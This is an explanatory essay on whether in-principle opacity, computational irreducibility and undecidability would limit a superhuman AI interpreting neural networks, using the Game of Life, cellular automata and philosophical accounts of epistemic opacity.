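# Whether in-principle opacity limits superhuman AI interpreters as well as humans

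## What do opacity, irreducibility and undecidability mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted automatically during training. Anyone who has the weights can read them and repeat every calculation that leads from an input to an output, but people who do this still mostly cannot tell what the network is doing or why. One proposal is to have other AI systems interpret the network for them. Whether a far more capable AI could succeed depends on why people fail. People may fail because they are slow and lack the right concepts, which a better reader might overcome, or because something about the network prevents anyone from understanding it. Writers on complexity and computation describe some processes as opaque or unpredictable "in principle", but they use that phrase for claims of very different strength.

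Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time when the agent does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to the agent when the agent, given its nature, could never know all of them. Which elements matter also depends on the agent. For example, one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial.

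Both definitions mention an agent, so a process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives the example of teams of human computers who produced huge mathematical tables by hand during the French Revolution. Each worker needed to understand only her own step, and the rest could be opaque to her, while the mathematician in charge could in principle check the whole process. Philosophers disagree about whether opacity always depends on the agent (agent-relative accounts) or can arise from the process itself (agent-neutral accounts).

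Humphreys argued that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group of people can in practice reproduce or understand them. Ratti (2026) recounts in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks, because a network constructs its own internal representations during training and people cannot simply read off what those representations refer to. Both claims are about people, so they don't show that a non-human reader would face the same limit. A limit on every reader needs a different kind of argument, and the standard example is a game on a grid.

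### The Game of Life and weak emergence

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either living or dead. Time moves in steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise it dies. There are no other rules and no element of chance, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows.

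One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five living cells:

```
. O O
O O .
. O .
```

Anyone can work out the first step by hand. The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies. The empty corners at top left and bottom left have three each and come alive. The other four cells survive, so five cells become six. The count then rises unevenly. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* (Alcover, 2016) lists 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11 and 18 for the next seven steps.

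Some patterns grow for ever. According to Runestone Academy's *Conway’s Conjecture*, Conway conjectured that none would, but a team led by Bill Gosper then found a "glider gun", a pattern that keeps emitting small travelling shapes called gliders. The R pentomino also emits gliders, so it might grow for ever too. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, uses the question of whether it does as his example and observes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to let the game run.

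The answer is no. The pattern settles after 1103 steps, a figure that LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* also gives, and Alcover's count stays at 116 living cells from that step on. "Settles" needs a little care. The remains are blocks and other shapes that stay put, a few that blink back and forth, and six gliders that will never hit anything. The number of cells is therefore constant while the gliders travel outward without end. (Bedau puts the final state in a region of 51 by 109 cells, which must leave the gliders out.)

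Bedau bases his definition of weak emergence on cases like this. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent when one can derive it from the small-scale rules and conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules repeatedly. He denies that the need for simulation reflects human weakness. Even a "Laplacian supercalculator", he argues, would have to simulate, though she would do it much faster than people do. The name refers to an intellect imagined by the physicist Laplace that could compute the whole future from the present.

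That is a claim about every reasoner, and it goes further than the evidence for this one pattern. Nobody currently knows a shortcut for the R pentomino, but establishing that none exists would require a mathematical proof.

### Irreducibility, undecidability and worst-case hardness

Computational irreducibility is the same idea without the distinction between large-scale and small-scale states. A process is computationally irreducible when its outcome can't be found with substantially less work than running it. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that predicting such a system takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself takes. He points out that the orbit of an idealised planet, by contrast, follows a straightforward formula, so an astronomer can calculate the planet's position a thousand years from now without working through the years between. Zwirn (2023) writes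 in *Explaining Emergence* that for some patterns in Life, the only way to learn what they become after 1000 steps is to go through the 999 before.

A faster computer performs the same steps sooner but skips none of them, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) argues for non-trivial processes in general. Making "substantially less work" exact requires a technical definition, and Zwirn concedes that nobody has yet proved even well-known candidates irreducible under his own formal definition.

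A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, gives an example about tiling. Each question asks whether a given finite set of square tiles with coloured edges, with unlimited copies of each, can cover an endless floor. Touching edges must match, and no tile may be rotated or reflected. The answer is easy to find for many sets, but Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every set.

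A single question, Poonen adds, cannot be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. So the fate of the R pentomino was never undecidable. The undecidable problem is whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever stabilise. Bedau derives this result from the halting problem, the question whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable. One can build a general-purpose computer out of glider guns and other Life patterns, so a method that predicted the fate of every pattern would also predict whether any given program halts. Calling one particular neural network "undecidable" therefore means nothing until somebody specifies the family of questions.

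Other questions are decidable but may take too much computation to answer. Worst-case hardness is the amount of computation that the hardest instances of a problem require, which may be more than the instances that come up in practice require. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates hardness with student housing. Four hundred students apply for one hundred places, and the Dean supplies a list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a proposed hundred against the list is quick, but trying every possible hundred is hopeless because there are more combinations than atoms in the known universe.

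Yet some of the Dean's lists are easy to satisfy. If a list has 300 pairs or fewer, the organiser can strike off one student from each pair and still have at least a hundred left, none of them in conflict. Other lists seem hard, but nobody has proved that there is no quick method for solving them. This is the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

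Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published competing proofs on a "mathematical cousin" of it. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. A proof that P equals NP might change less than it seems, because proving that fast methods exist need not supply one fast enough to use.

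### Three strengths of "in principle"

A claim that a process is opaque in principle can mean one of three things. The weakest is that humans can't understand it because of limits in their speed, memory or concepts, which a better reasoner could overcome. In a recent example from mathematics, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had gained very little understanding from it because the 166-page manuscript was so dense. One of them thought that serious rewriting would make it useful to the field. There is no sign in this case that a reader with more patience and a better memory would have failed to understand the proof.

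A resource limit binds every reasoner with feasible time and memory. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute says that no future civilisation could build a computer able to solve the housing problem by brute force, which means checking every combination. A cleverer method would remove this limit, and for many problems the belief that no such method exists rests on long failure to find one. A resource limit can also prevent reasoners from predicting an irreducible process, but only when the process runs for more steps than they can feasibly compute. A laptop can easily run the R pentomino's 1103 steps, so anyone with a laptop can find out what happens to the pattern, even if it allows no shortcut.

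A computability limit applies to every reasoner that works by algorithm, however much time and memory it has. The earlier question of whether an arbitrary Life pattern ever stabilises is an example. It is the only one of the three examples with a proof that covers every possible method, and also the easiest to overstate. The theorem shows that no single procedure can be right about all patterns, but it does not identify any pattern whose fate must stay unknown.

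Humphreys defines essential opacity by what is impossible given the nature of the agent, so the term is compatible with any of these strengths. For a human agent, a human limit is enough. An argument that neural networks are essentially opaque to people may therefore be correct without implying that they are opaque to a machine.

A superhuman interpreter is an AI system that explains or checks another system, the target system, and exceeds people in speed, memory and concepts. It may do in an hour what would take a team of people centuries, hold the whole target in memory at once, and form concepts that no human language has a word for. It also has full access to the target's weights.

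The new concepts may matter more than the access. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and somebody would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Similarly, somebody with a complete record of a network's arithmetic would still have to recognise the patterns in it.

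The superhuman interpreter has finite time and memory, and it can reach answers only by computing them. Humphreys dismisses as "a philosophical fantasy" the suggestion of a future computer that calculates every state of a system in no time at all, and we cannot assume such a computer when arguing about real AI systems. The superhuman interpreter is thus a bounded reasoner, as people are if they too think by computation. It can exceed human limits but is still subject to limits on resources and computability.

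### Interpreting, predicting and verifying

Those limits rule out different things depending on whether the task is to predict, interpret or verify a network. To predict a network is to state its output on some input before the network produces it. Humphreys treats this timing as part of prediction, since a weather model that finished its run long after the weather had arrived would be useless for forecasting. A second copy of the network on faster hardware would predict the output perfectly without explaining it. To interpret a network is to describe how its outputs come about, in terms that the interpreter can use for further reasoning. To verify it is to establish that its behaviour meets a stated standard, often over more inputs than anyone could try. Ratti draws a similar distinction for machine learning in science, between "tracing" how a result came about and "tracking" whether a tool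 meets the standards of its field.

Explanation and prediction do not always go together in practice. Somebody who knows exactly how a chess program searches through future moves can explain its play and still be unable to predict its next move without doing the search. Conversely, Bedau notes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey, so a person may have a correct prediction without knowing why it is correct. Similarly, the mathematicians who read OpenAI's proof were fairly confident of the result but learned little about fluids from it.

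A good test score also doesn't establish what a network has learned. Ratti describes networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy, using non-medical information mistakenly encoded in the images. Such a network meets the standard of accuracy on these images but not the standard doctors care about, and noticing the difference may require some interpretation.

Much can be known about the Game of Life even when individual outcomes can't be predicted. Bedau writes that, in general, nobody can tell whether a given starting pattern will soon produce a glider except by watching it run. But watching many random patterns shows that most of them do, and with enough runs one can measure the proportion accurately and state it as a small statistical law. Some patterns don't need to be run at all. If the grid holds only sparsely scattered blocks and simple blinking shapes,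 a little reflection shows that no glider will ever appear.

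## Is opacity relative to the observer or built into the process?

When people cannot understand a process, a better interpreter helps only if the difficulty came from the people's own limitations. Agent-relative accounts of opacity imply that changing the interpreter can in principle remove it, while agent-neutral accounts imply that the new interpreter would still face some of it.

Someone who has to act on a result today can often ignore whether its opacity is relative to the observer or built into the process. A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber describes opacity as a decision-maker's inability to survey the steps from input to output in time, and sets aside whether physical reality or a cost-benefit choice is responsible. Anyone planning to build a superhuman interpreter can't ignore the question, because the plan assumes that a better interpreter would help.

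### The clause about the agent's nature

Humphreys defines essential opacity in terms of what an agent X could never know "given the nature of" X. The same process can therefore be essentially opaque to X but clear to an agent Y with a different nature. Essential opacity is relative to a kind of agent, even though the word "essential" suggests a permanent feature of the process.

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024), San Pedro distinguishes essential opacity from ordinary opacity. A process that is merely opaque to a student in September may be transparent to her by June. Essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes are fixed. He also points out that equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves, though a process that carries them out can be. A programmer may therefore understand every line of a program and still find a long run of it opaque.

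San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. An agent can learn more about a process over time, two agents can know different amounts about it at the same time, and one process can be more opaque to an agent than another process is. When opacity is essential, the agent's nature sets a minimum that the agent can't get below. A more capable agent may have a lower minimum, or none. Treating opacity as a matter of degree suits the study of neural networks, where an interpreter that explains most of a network's behaviour has made progress even if part of it stays obscure. But San Pedro leaves open how to measure the degrees, and without a measure nobody can say how much lower a machine's minimum would be than a person's.

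It is also unclear what belongs to an agent's "nature". Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes Humphreys to mean practical impossibility, which depends on the agent's limited time, money and computing power. Better techniques let the agent use those resources more efficiently, so less is impossible for it. On this reading, the same agent can escape essential opacity by getting a better tool, though Zednik allows that some systems may stay opaque even with the most powerful techniques. If an agent's capacities are fixed, as San Pedro assumes, one has to decide whether a person with a powerful new tool is still the same agent.

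In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) recounts a similar dispute among philosophers of mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians cannot survey this proof, because nobody could check it by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration, with a computer's help. If Teller is right, a person who uses a superhuman interpreter may also be able to survey the target system, whereas if Tymoczko is right, only the interpreter surveys it and the person has to rely on its output.

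### Which elements matter, and to whom

Zednik holds that a computing system is opaque only to some agent, never in itself. Whether it is opaque depends partly on the agent's resources and purposes. In his example, a bank uses machine learning to estimate loan risk. A teller who types in applications needs to know what kind of entry the income field takes and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the system has to find the variables inside it that carry information from input to output.

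A complete list of the weights would satisfy neither the teller nor the engineer. The teller has no use for it. The engineer usually has it already and still wants an explanation, because what a network has learned often doesn't correspond neatly to individual weights. A superhuman interpreter would also start with the weights but without an explanation of what the network has learned.

Beisbart objects to letting the agent's interests decide which elements matter. Many processes would then be transparent to a person simply because she didn't care how they worked. He also sees a dilemma about the size of the elements, since a climate simulation no longer counts as opaque whether they are large or small. If the elements are the simulation's calculated states at particular times, a scientist can know them, because they are few and appear in the output. If they are single additions, nobody can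 know all of them, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek avoid the dilemma by counting a simulation as opaque when nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. The whole calculation is too long to check by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart agrees that this describes something real but finds it too narrow, because a method can also be hard to understand. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

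Under this definition, people can call a simulation opaque without saying to whom, much as they call a mushroom poisonous without adding "to people", but the reference to people is still implied. Beisbart suggests that opacity without qualification means opacity to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability. His account is therefore agent-relative, with humans as the fixed standard. If an AI came to understand a climate model perfectly, the model would stay as opaque as before unless the AI also made it easier for people to understand. That is a reasonable way to talk about science done by people, but it gives no evidence about whether an AI could understand the model.

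### Opacity that does not come from the reader

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that accounts in Humphreys's tradition are incomplete. They explain opacity by an agent's lack of skill, failure to follow good practice, or nature. Alvarado argues that these limitations cannot explain some of the opacity in computer simulations and machine learning, because it neither arises from them nor responds to them.

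The Game of Life provides a simple case of this kind if one asks about the past instead of the future. A single living cell on an otherwise empty grid has no living neighbours, so it dies at the next step and leaves the grid empty. An empty grid also stays empty. An observer who sees only the empty grid can't tell which of the two came before, and speed, memory and better concepts don't help, because both pasts lead to the same present. An observer who had watched the previous step would know. The opacity thus depends on what evidence the observer has, not on the observer's ability, and keeping records would prevent it. Similarly, if two different training runs could end in the same weights, nobody could tell from the weights alone which run had produced them.

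For most questions about what a trained network does, a reader who has the weights and the input is missing no information, because together they determine the output (any random choices can be recorded). If the network is still opaque to every possible reader, the reason must be something other than lost evidence.

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, look for such a reason in high-energy physics, where researchers use simulations and neural networks to search for new particles. They distinguish fundamental from contingent opacity and argue that both exist. But they class as contingent both the opacity typical of simulations, which comes from complexity, and the opacity typical of machine learning, which comes from the method. They argue that physicists can overcome both of these to a certain extent. So even philosophers who believe in fundamental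 opacity need not think that neural networks have it merely because they are neural networks.

### Bedau's supercalculator

Bedau argues in more detail that a difficulty lies in the process. He says the modal terms in his definition of weak emergence (one "can" derive the state, but "only" by simulation) are metaphysical, not epistemological. The definition requires that a derivation exist and that every such derivation be a simulation, whether or not anyone has found one.

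The number 13 is prime because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to give 13, and it would be prime even if nobody had ever tried to factor it. Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on anyone's skill at multiplication. The same reasoning applies to Bedau's supercalculator, an imagined being who calculates far faster than people. If no derivation avoids simulation, she cannot find one, however fast she calculates.

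Showing that a given state really is like this is harder. Bedau knows of no proof for the R pentomino. He treats the question as one of mathematical fact, which somebody could in principle prove unless it is undecidable, though the proof might be too hard for humans to find or evaluate. Even without a proof, he thinks the claim has ample empirical support. But much of that support is that people have found no shortcut, which is weak evidence about whether a much better mathematician would find one. Results on computational irreducibility might provide firmer evidence.

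Bedau also mentions, without pursuing it, the possibility that a state could be derived without simulation, but only in vastly more steps than any human could grasp. To people, such a state would look just like a weakly emergent one. A superhuman interpreter might be able to follow the derivation and perhaps learn something from it that the simulation doesn't show.

Suppose, though, that Bedau is right about a particular pattern and the supercalculator has to simulate it. Once she has, she knows the state of every cell at every step. If those steps are the elements that matter, the process is no longer opaque to her on Humphreys's definition. Bedau says that one can in principle predict weakly emergent states with complete certainty by simulating them.

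Bedau contrasts this with older views of emergence, including that of the philosopher C. D. Broad. In the 1920s Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the parts of a chemical compound and still could not predict its smell. No amount of calculation would give the archangel the missing knowledge, whereas the supercalculator only has a lot of calculating to do. Bedau therefore holds that the process itself has no shortcut, but it can still be transparent to anyone fast enough to run it.

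She might still fail to understand what she has calculated because, as Bedau notes, deriving a result by simulation can hide simpler explanations at a larger scale. Explanation became central to his later account of weak emergence. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) says that small-scale properties explain a weakly emergent property, but only in an especially complicated way. Explaining it requires following the local causes from one to the next, which he calls "crawling the causal web".

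Bedau considers three reasons for thinking that weak emergence exists only in the mind. First, it can seem merely epistemological compared with a stronger kind of emergence, in which wholes have causal powers that do not reduce to those of their parts. Second, people may call something emergent only because they don't yet know a simpler explanation. Third, an explanation may be complex only by human standards. Bedau replies that weak emergence is a distinctive kind of pattern in nature's network of small-scale causes, and that this network exists whether or not anyone tries to explain it.

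The reply works fairly well against the charge about human standards. If a causal network has no summary shorter than itself, a more intelligent reader won't find one either. The reply works less well against the charge of ignorance, because we can know that such networks exist without knowing which systems have them. Someone who fails to find a short explanation of a neural network can't infer from Bedau's argument that there is none.

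*Strengthening Weak Emergence* requires that the large-scale states be algorithmically compressible as well as impossible to derive without simulation. States are compressible if some description of them is much shorter than a full listing. The paper argues that this added requirement makes weak emergence metaphysical and not merely epistemic. This is more hopeful for an interpreter. It may have no quick way to calculate the large-scale behaviour from the rules, but there is a short description to find once it has observed the behaviour.

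### Does "simulation" depend on who is simulating?

Bedau's claim can be independent of the observer only if the definition of simulation is. If "simulation" meant whatever people do when they haven't found a better method, weak emergence would depend on people. Bedau avoids this by defining simulation as applying a system's small-scale rules repeatedly. But somebody still has to decide what the small parts are, how long a step is, and how much other reasoning may accompany the steps.

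A glider shows why the choice of parts matters. It consists of five living cells that return to their original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Finding a lone glider's position after 4000 steps takes 4000 updates if you track individual cells, but someone who knows the cycle can divide by four and move the glider 1000 cells along the diagonal. This shortcut existed before anyone noticed it, so on Bedau's definition the position of a lone glider was never weakly emergent.

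Suppose a large pattern contains many gliders, and a reader works out its future by moving whole gliders around and consulting a table of their collisions. She is taking a shortcut if the pattern's parts are cells, but simulating it if they are gliders. Cells are the natural choice in the Game of Life, since there is nothing smaller. A neural network has several candidates for its parts, including single multiplications, artificial neurons, whole layers and learned features. The length of a step is also a matter of choice in any physical system that changes continuously.

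It is just as hard to say how much other reasoning simulation can include. A finite run cannot show on its own whether the R pentomino grows for ever, so after 1103 steps someone still has to reason that what remains will never grow. People also skip the empty regions of the endless grid, because a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. Bedau's own example would fail his definition if simulation excluded all such reasoning, but allowing any amount would leave no clear boundary between simulation and ordinary mathematical proof.

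Whether predicting a system's behavior requires simulation depends on how the system is described, but not on the observer's abilities. Once the parts, the steps and the permitted reasoning are fixed, a shorter route either exists or doesn't, whoever is looking for it. A more capable interpreter can still find a new description, as people did when they began to describe the Game of Life in terms of gliders as well as cells. An AI with superhuman concepts might therefore avoid much of the simulation without refuting Bedau's claims about the original description.

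### An agent with unlimited computing power

*From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines an agent-relative account of emergence with formal limits. On this account, emergence occurs when an agent observes a system and discovers a concise model that predicts its large-scale behaviour, and the agent could not have derived this model algorithmically from the small-scale rules. The agent has unlimited computing power, so time and memory are not obstacles.

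The agent still faces some barriers. A finite system has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself, so the agent can answer any question about its future by simulating it for long enough. In general, though, the agent can't shorten the simulation. If the system can be any size, some families of questions about it are undecidable. The preprint's main result instead concerns the search for a short description after the simulation ends.

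The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin tosses. Some strings can't be compressed at all, because there are too few shorter programs to print every string of a given length. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string). Even if each shorter string were a program that printed a different three-digit string, one three-digit string would have no shorter program. The same holds at every length, since there are 2ⁿ strings of length n and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A concise model of a system's behaviour may therefore not exist.

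When a shorter program does exist, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the shortest one. The agent could try all programs in order of length and check which ones print the right string. But some will keep running without printing anything, and because the halting problem is undecidable, the agent has no general way to tell whether such a program will finish. The agent may therefore have the complete record of a simulation and still not know whether a better explanation of that record exists.

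The preprint's claim that this limit applies even to a 16-bit sensor reading is too strong. There are only 65,536 possible readings, and some finite table gives the correct complexity of each. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for strings of every length.

An interpreter may also not need the shortest description. If it finds a short program, it can run the program and check that the output matches the data, even if it can't always prove that no shorter program exists. Physicists have never had to prove that the laws of heat or fluid flow are the shortest possible descriptions. The preprint counts these laws among the fortunate exceptions and attributes them to symmetry, averaging and similar special structure. Whether trained neural networks have enough structure of this kind is an empirical question.

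### A limit on every agent of a kind

An agent-relative account can contain limits that unlimited computing power cannot remove, because the agent still works by algorithm. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* notes that a system's rules fix even its undecidable facts, so a "Laplacean reasoner", which doesn't have to compute its answers, would in principle know them. Replacing the algorithmic agent with this reasoner would remove the limit, just as replacing one agent with another can remove essential opacity on Humphreys's definition.

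Strictly speaking, then, a computability limit is relative to an extremely wide class of agents, which includes every computer that anyone knows how to build, and people too if they think by computation. Bedau's 2008 paper describes a similar class with the term "naturalistic epistemic agent", meaning one with no magical abilities such as infinite storage. Calling a limit agent-neutral does little harm when it holds for all such agents, but it is misleading when someone has shown the limit only for humans.

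A computability limit also meets one of Alvarado's conditions but not another. Improving the agent's speed, memory or concepts doesn't remove the limit, so in that respect it is independent of the agent. But the agent's nature is still part of the explanation. No general method can predict what an arbitrary Life pattern will do, because Life patterns can carry out any computation and the reader can only compute. If either of these facts were different, the limit would no longer hold.

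### One process and three readers

Suppose we want to know how many cells will be alive after a Life pattern has run for ten billion steps, and there is no shortcut to the answer. A person working by hand at one step a minute would need about 19,000 years. An AI a million times faster would need about a week. An ideal calculator with unlimited time and memory would still have to compute the answer. None of the writers discusses this example, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their accounts to it, with the steps of the run as the elements that matter.

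| Account | Person working by hand | AI a million times faster | Ideal calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Essentially opaque | Opaque until the run is over, then transparent | Opaque until the run is over, then transparent |
| San Pedro | Opaque to a high degree, with a floor | Less opaque each day, with no floor | Less opaque with each step, with no floor |
| Zednik | Opaque, but better tools could change this | Transparent if the steps provide the explanation it needs | Transparent on the same condition |
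| Beisbart | Opaque | No separate verdict, since the standard is human difficulty | No separate verdict |
| Alvarado | Opaque, but only because the person is slow | No agent-neutral opacity from the length of the run | No agent-neutral opacity from the length of the run |
| Bedau | Must simulate and cannot finish | Must simulate and finishes in a week | Must simulate |
| *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* | Cannot finish, and has no general method for finding the shortest description | Can finish, but has no general method for finding the shortest description | Can finish, but has no general method for finding the shortest description |

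All three readers equally need to simulate and lack a general method for finding the shortest description. Neither difficulty prevents a reader with enough time from learning how many cells are alive.

The AI's advantage, unlike the ideal calculator's, depends on the length of the run. If the pattern had to run for 10²⁰ steps, the AI would need about 190 million years, and the process would be essentially opaque to it as well. Another millionfold increase in speed would reduce the time to about 190 years.

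She would have trouble determining whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle, because that question is undecidable. If the pattern does settle, she will eventually see it happen. If it doesn't, she may recognise why, as with a glider gun that fires into empty space, but for some patterns she could simulate for ever without learning the answer.

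## Would a faster mind still have to simulate an irreducible process?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who proposed the idea of computational irreducibility, believes that even a vastly more intelligent mind would have to simulate an irreducible process, and he explicitly applies this to AI. If he is right, a superhuman interpreter has no general way to predict a target system's behavior using less computation than the system itself does. His argument combines theorems with a sweeping conjecture about nature, and the theorems alone support a weaker conclusion.

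### Wolfram's argument

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram treats everything that happens as a computation. A system computes its next state by following its rules. Anyone who tries to predict the system also has to compute, whether with a brain, a computer or a neural network. Wolfram says the predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system to get the outcome without working through the steps.

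Wolfram argues that a predictor can't systematically "jump ahead" of an irreducible process, even if the predictor is an AI. He bases this on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that systems above a low threshold of complexity generally perform computations of equal sophistication. Given enough time and memory, a very simple system can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, so the supercomputer has no higher kind of computation to predict it with.

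Wolfram thinks science is still possible because every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that someone can work out with limited effort. The regular motion of a lone glider in the Game of Life would be one. He expects AI to help people find more.

A larger mind might go further. In his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram compares a cat's roughly 100 million neurons with a person's 100 billion and asks what 100 trillion would make possible. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and he thinks of the concept behind each as roughly a pocket of reducibility that people found worth naming. Neural networks can already contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which have no word in any human language. A bigger brain could keep more of these pockets in mind and use them to build a more precise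 model of the world. But the model would never be complete, and the bigger brain would still have to answer some questions by simulating the process step by step.

The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) restates its most important part as the claim that any process which settles neither into a constant state nor into an oscillation is a universal computer, which can carry out any computation given the right starting conditions. Mathematicians have proved this for only a few simple systems, and extending it to natural processes is a further conjecture. The claim that there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility is easier to accept, but those pockets may not contain the answers anyone wants. For example, if influence spreads by one cell per step, we can tell without a simulation that a change can't affect a cell a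 thousand places away within 999 steps.

Even if the principle is true, two computers of equal sophistication can take very different numbers of steps to reach the same answer. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, limit this difference with a theorem that nobody can speed up a universal computer by more than a small factor across all the programs it might run. The proof uses the fact that some problems are solvable in slightly more than n² steps but not in n². A method that got every program's output much sooner would solve those problems in fewer steps than they require. So no shortcut works for every program, although any particular program may have one.

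Complicated behaviour is poor evidence that a particular system has no shortcut. Much of this debate concerns "elementary" cellular automata, rows of black and white cells. At each step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram sorts the 256 possible rules into four classes, whose patterns become uniform, repeat, look random, or mix order and randomness. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Wolfram holds that the last two classes are irreducible.

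Rule 90 belongs to the random-looking class. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. To find a cell's colour after 1,024 steps, an observer can skip the simulation and look at only two cells in the first row, 1,024 places to the left and right. The cell will be black if exactly one of those two was black. The same shortcut works for any power of two, so 1,000 steps take only six jumps (512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8). Wolfram himself counts additive automata like this one among those whose outcomes parallel computers can find quickly.

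### What irreducibility would mean exactly

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses a colony of bacteria that starts from one cell and doubles every generation to show how much work a shortcut can save. Suppose no bacterium dies and we want the number after 20 generations. Adding a new bacterium for each existing one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … additions, or 1,048,575 in all. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 multiplications. A third method takes five. It squares 2 to get 4, squares again to get 16, doubles once to get 32, and then squares twice more to get 1,024 and 1,048,576.

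The doubling method still goes through the generations one at a time, but it is a huge improvement on the first method. So lacking a formula that goes straight to generation 20 wouldn't by itself make the original process irreducible.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore examine two conditions. The first is that no method finds the nth state in substantially fewer steps than the most efficient simulation. The second is that every method goes through approximately the same intermediate states as the system. The match need only be approximate because someone could simulate an automaton with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back at the end. This method never visits the original states, but it isn't a shortcut.

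They count a method as following the same path if it produces, in order, data from which a fixed program can recover each of the original states in much less time than an average step of the simulation takes. Their final definition uses only this condition about the path, because it implies the one about speed. Suppose a method follows the path, and we also run the recovery program at every stage. The combined method lists all the original states, so it is a simulation and can't be faster than the most efficient one. But running the recovery program added very little time, so the method can't have been much faster without it.

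Both conditions exclude speedups by a fixed factor, since these are always available. The colour of a cell after ten steps of an elementary automaton depends on 21 cells of the current row. A table with 2,097,152 entries, one for each possible colouring of those cells, lets a predictor advance ten steps at a time. Each extra step makes the table four times larger, so longer jumps soon become impractical.

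The definition also applies only to an infinite sequence of states. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single outcome just prints the answer. It makes no sense to call a single outcome irreducible, because the difficulty lies in having a method that works for every n.

Their list of candidates includes Rule 110, discussed below, and the powers of two written in base ten. The second looks doubtful. To reach 2 to the power of 1,000,000 by repeated doubling, a computer has to write roughly 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring needs only about 25 operations and skips nearly all the smaller powers. With modern methods for multiplying long numbers, squaring takes a tiny fraction of the work. Someone who knew only doubling might reasonably have thought there was no faster way.

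Zwirn and Delahaye also suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, there could be no way to "understand" consciousness, because they equate understanding with the ability to predict, or at least anticipate, the final state from the initial conditions. But explanation can be possible without prediction, or prediction without explanation, as with the chess program, so the consequences of irreducibility for interpretation need a separate argument.

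Tabatabaei Ghomi considers two further readings of irreducibility. The first, which he thinks is closest to Wolfram's own, relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every starting condition, whether a universal computer will eventually halt, but there may be many algorithms that each give the right answer for a broad range of starting conditions. The halting problem is also about what happens eventually, whereas most predictions are about a definite time.

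On the second reading, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. A standard example is finding the shortest route that visits each town on a list once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes an estimate that for 100 towns, a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries. The estimate must assume that the demon tries every route, because existing software solves problems of that size exactly. He points out that approximate solutions are much easier to find, and that researchers have found even an amoeba produces reasonable ones quickly.

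Neither reading fits the basic question of what colour a given cell will be after t steps. Simulating an elementary automaton answers it in about t² updates, so the question is decidable, and it isn't NP-hard unless P equals NP. Its difficulty is milder and concerns whether the steps must be done one after another.

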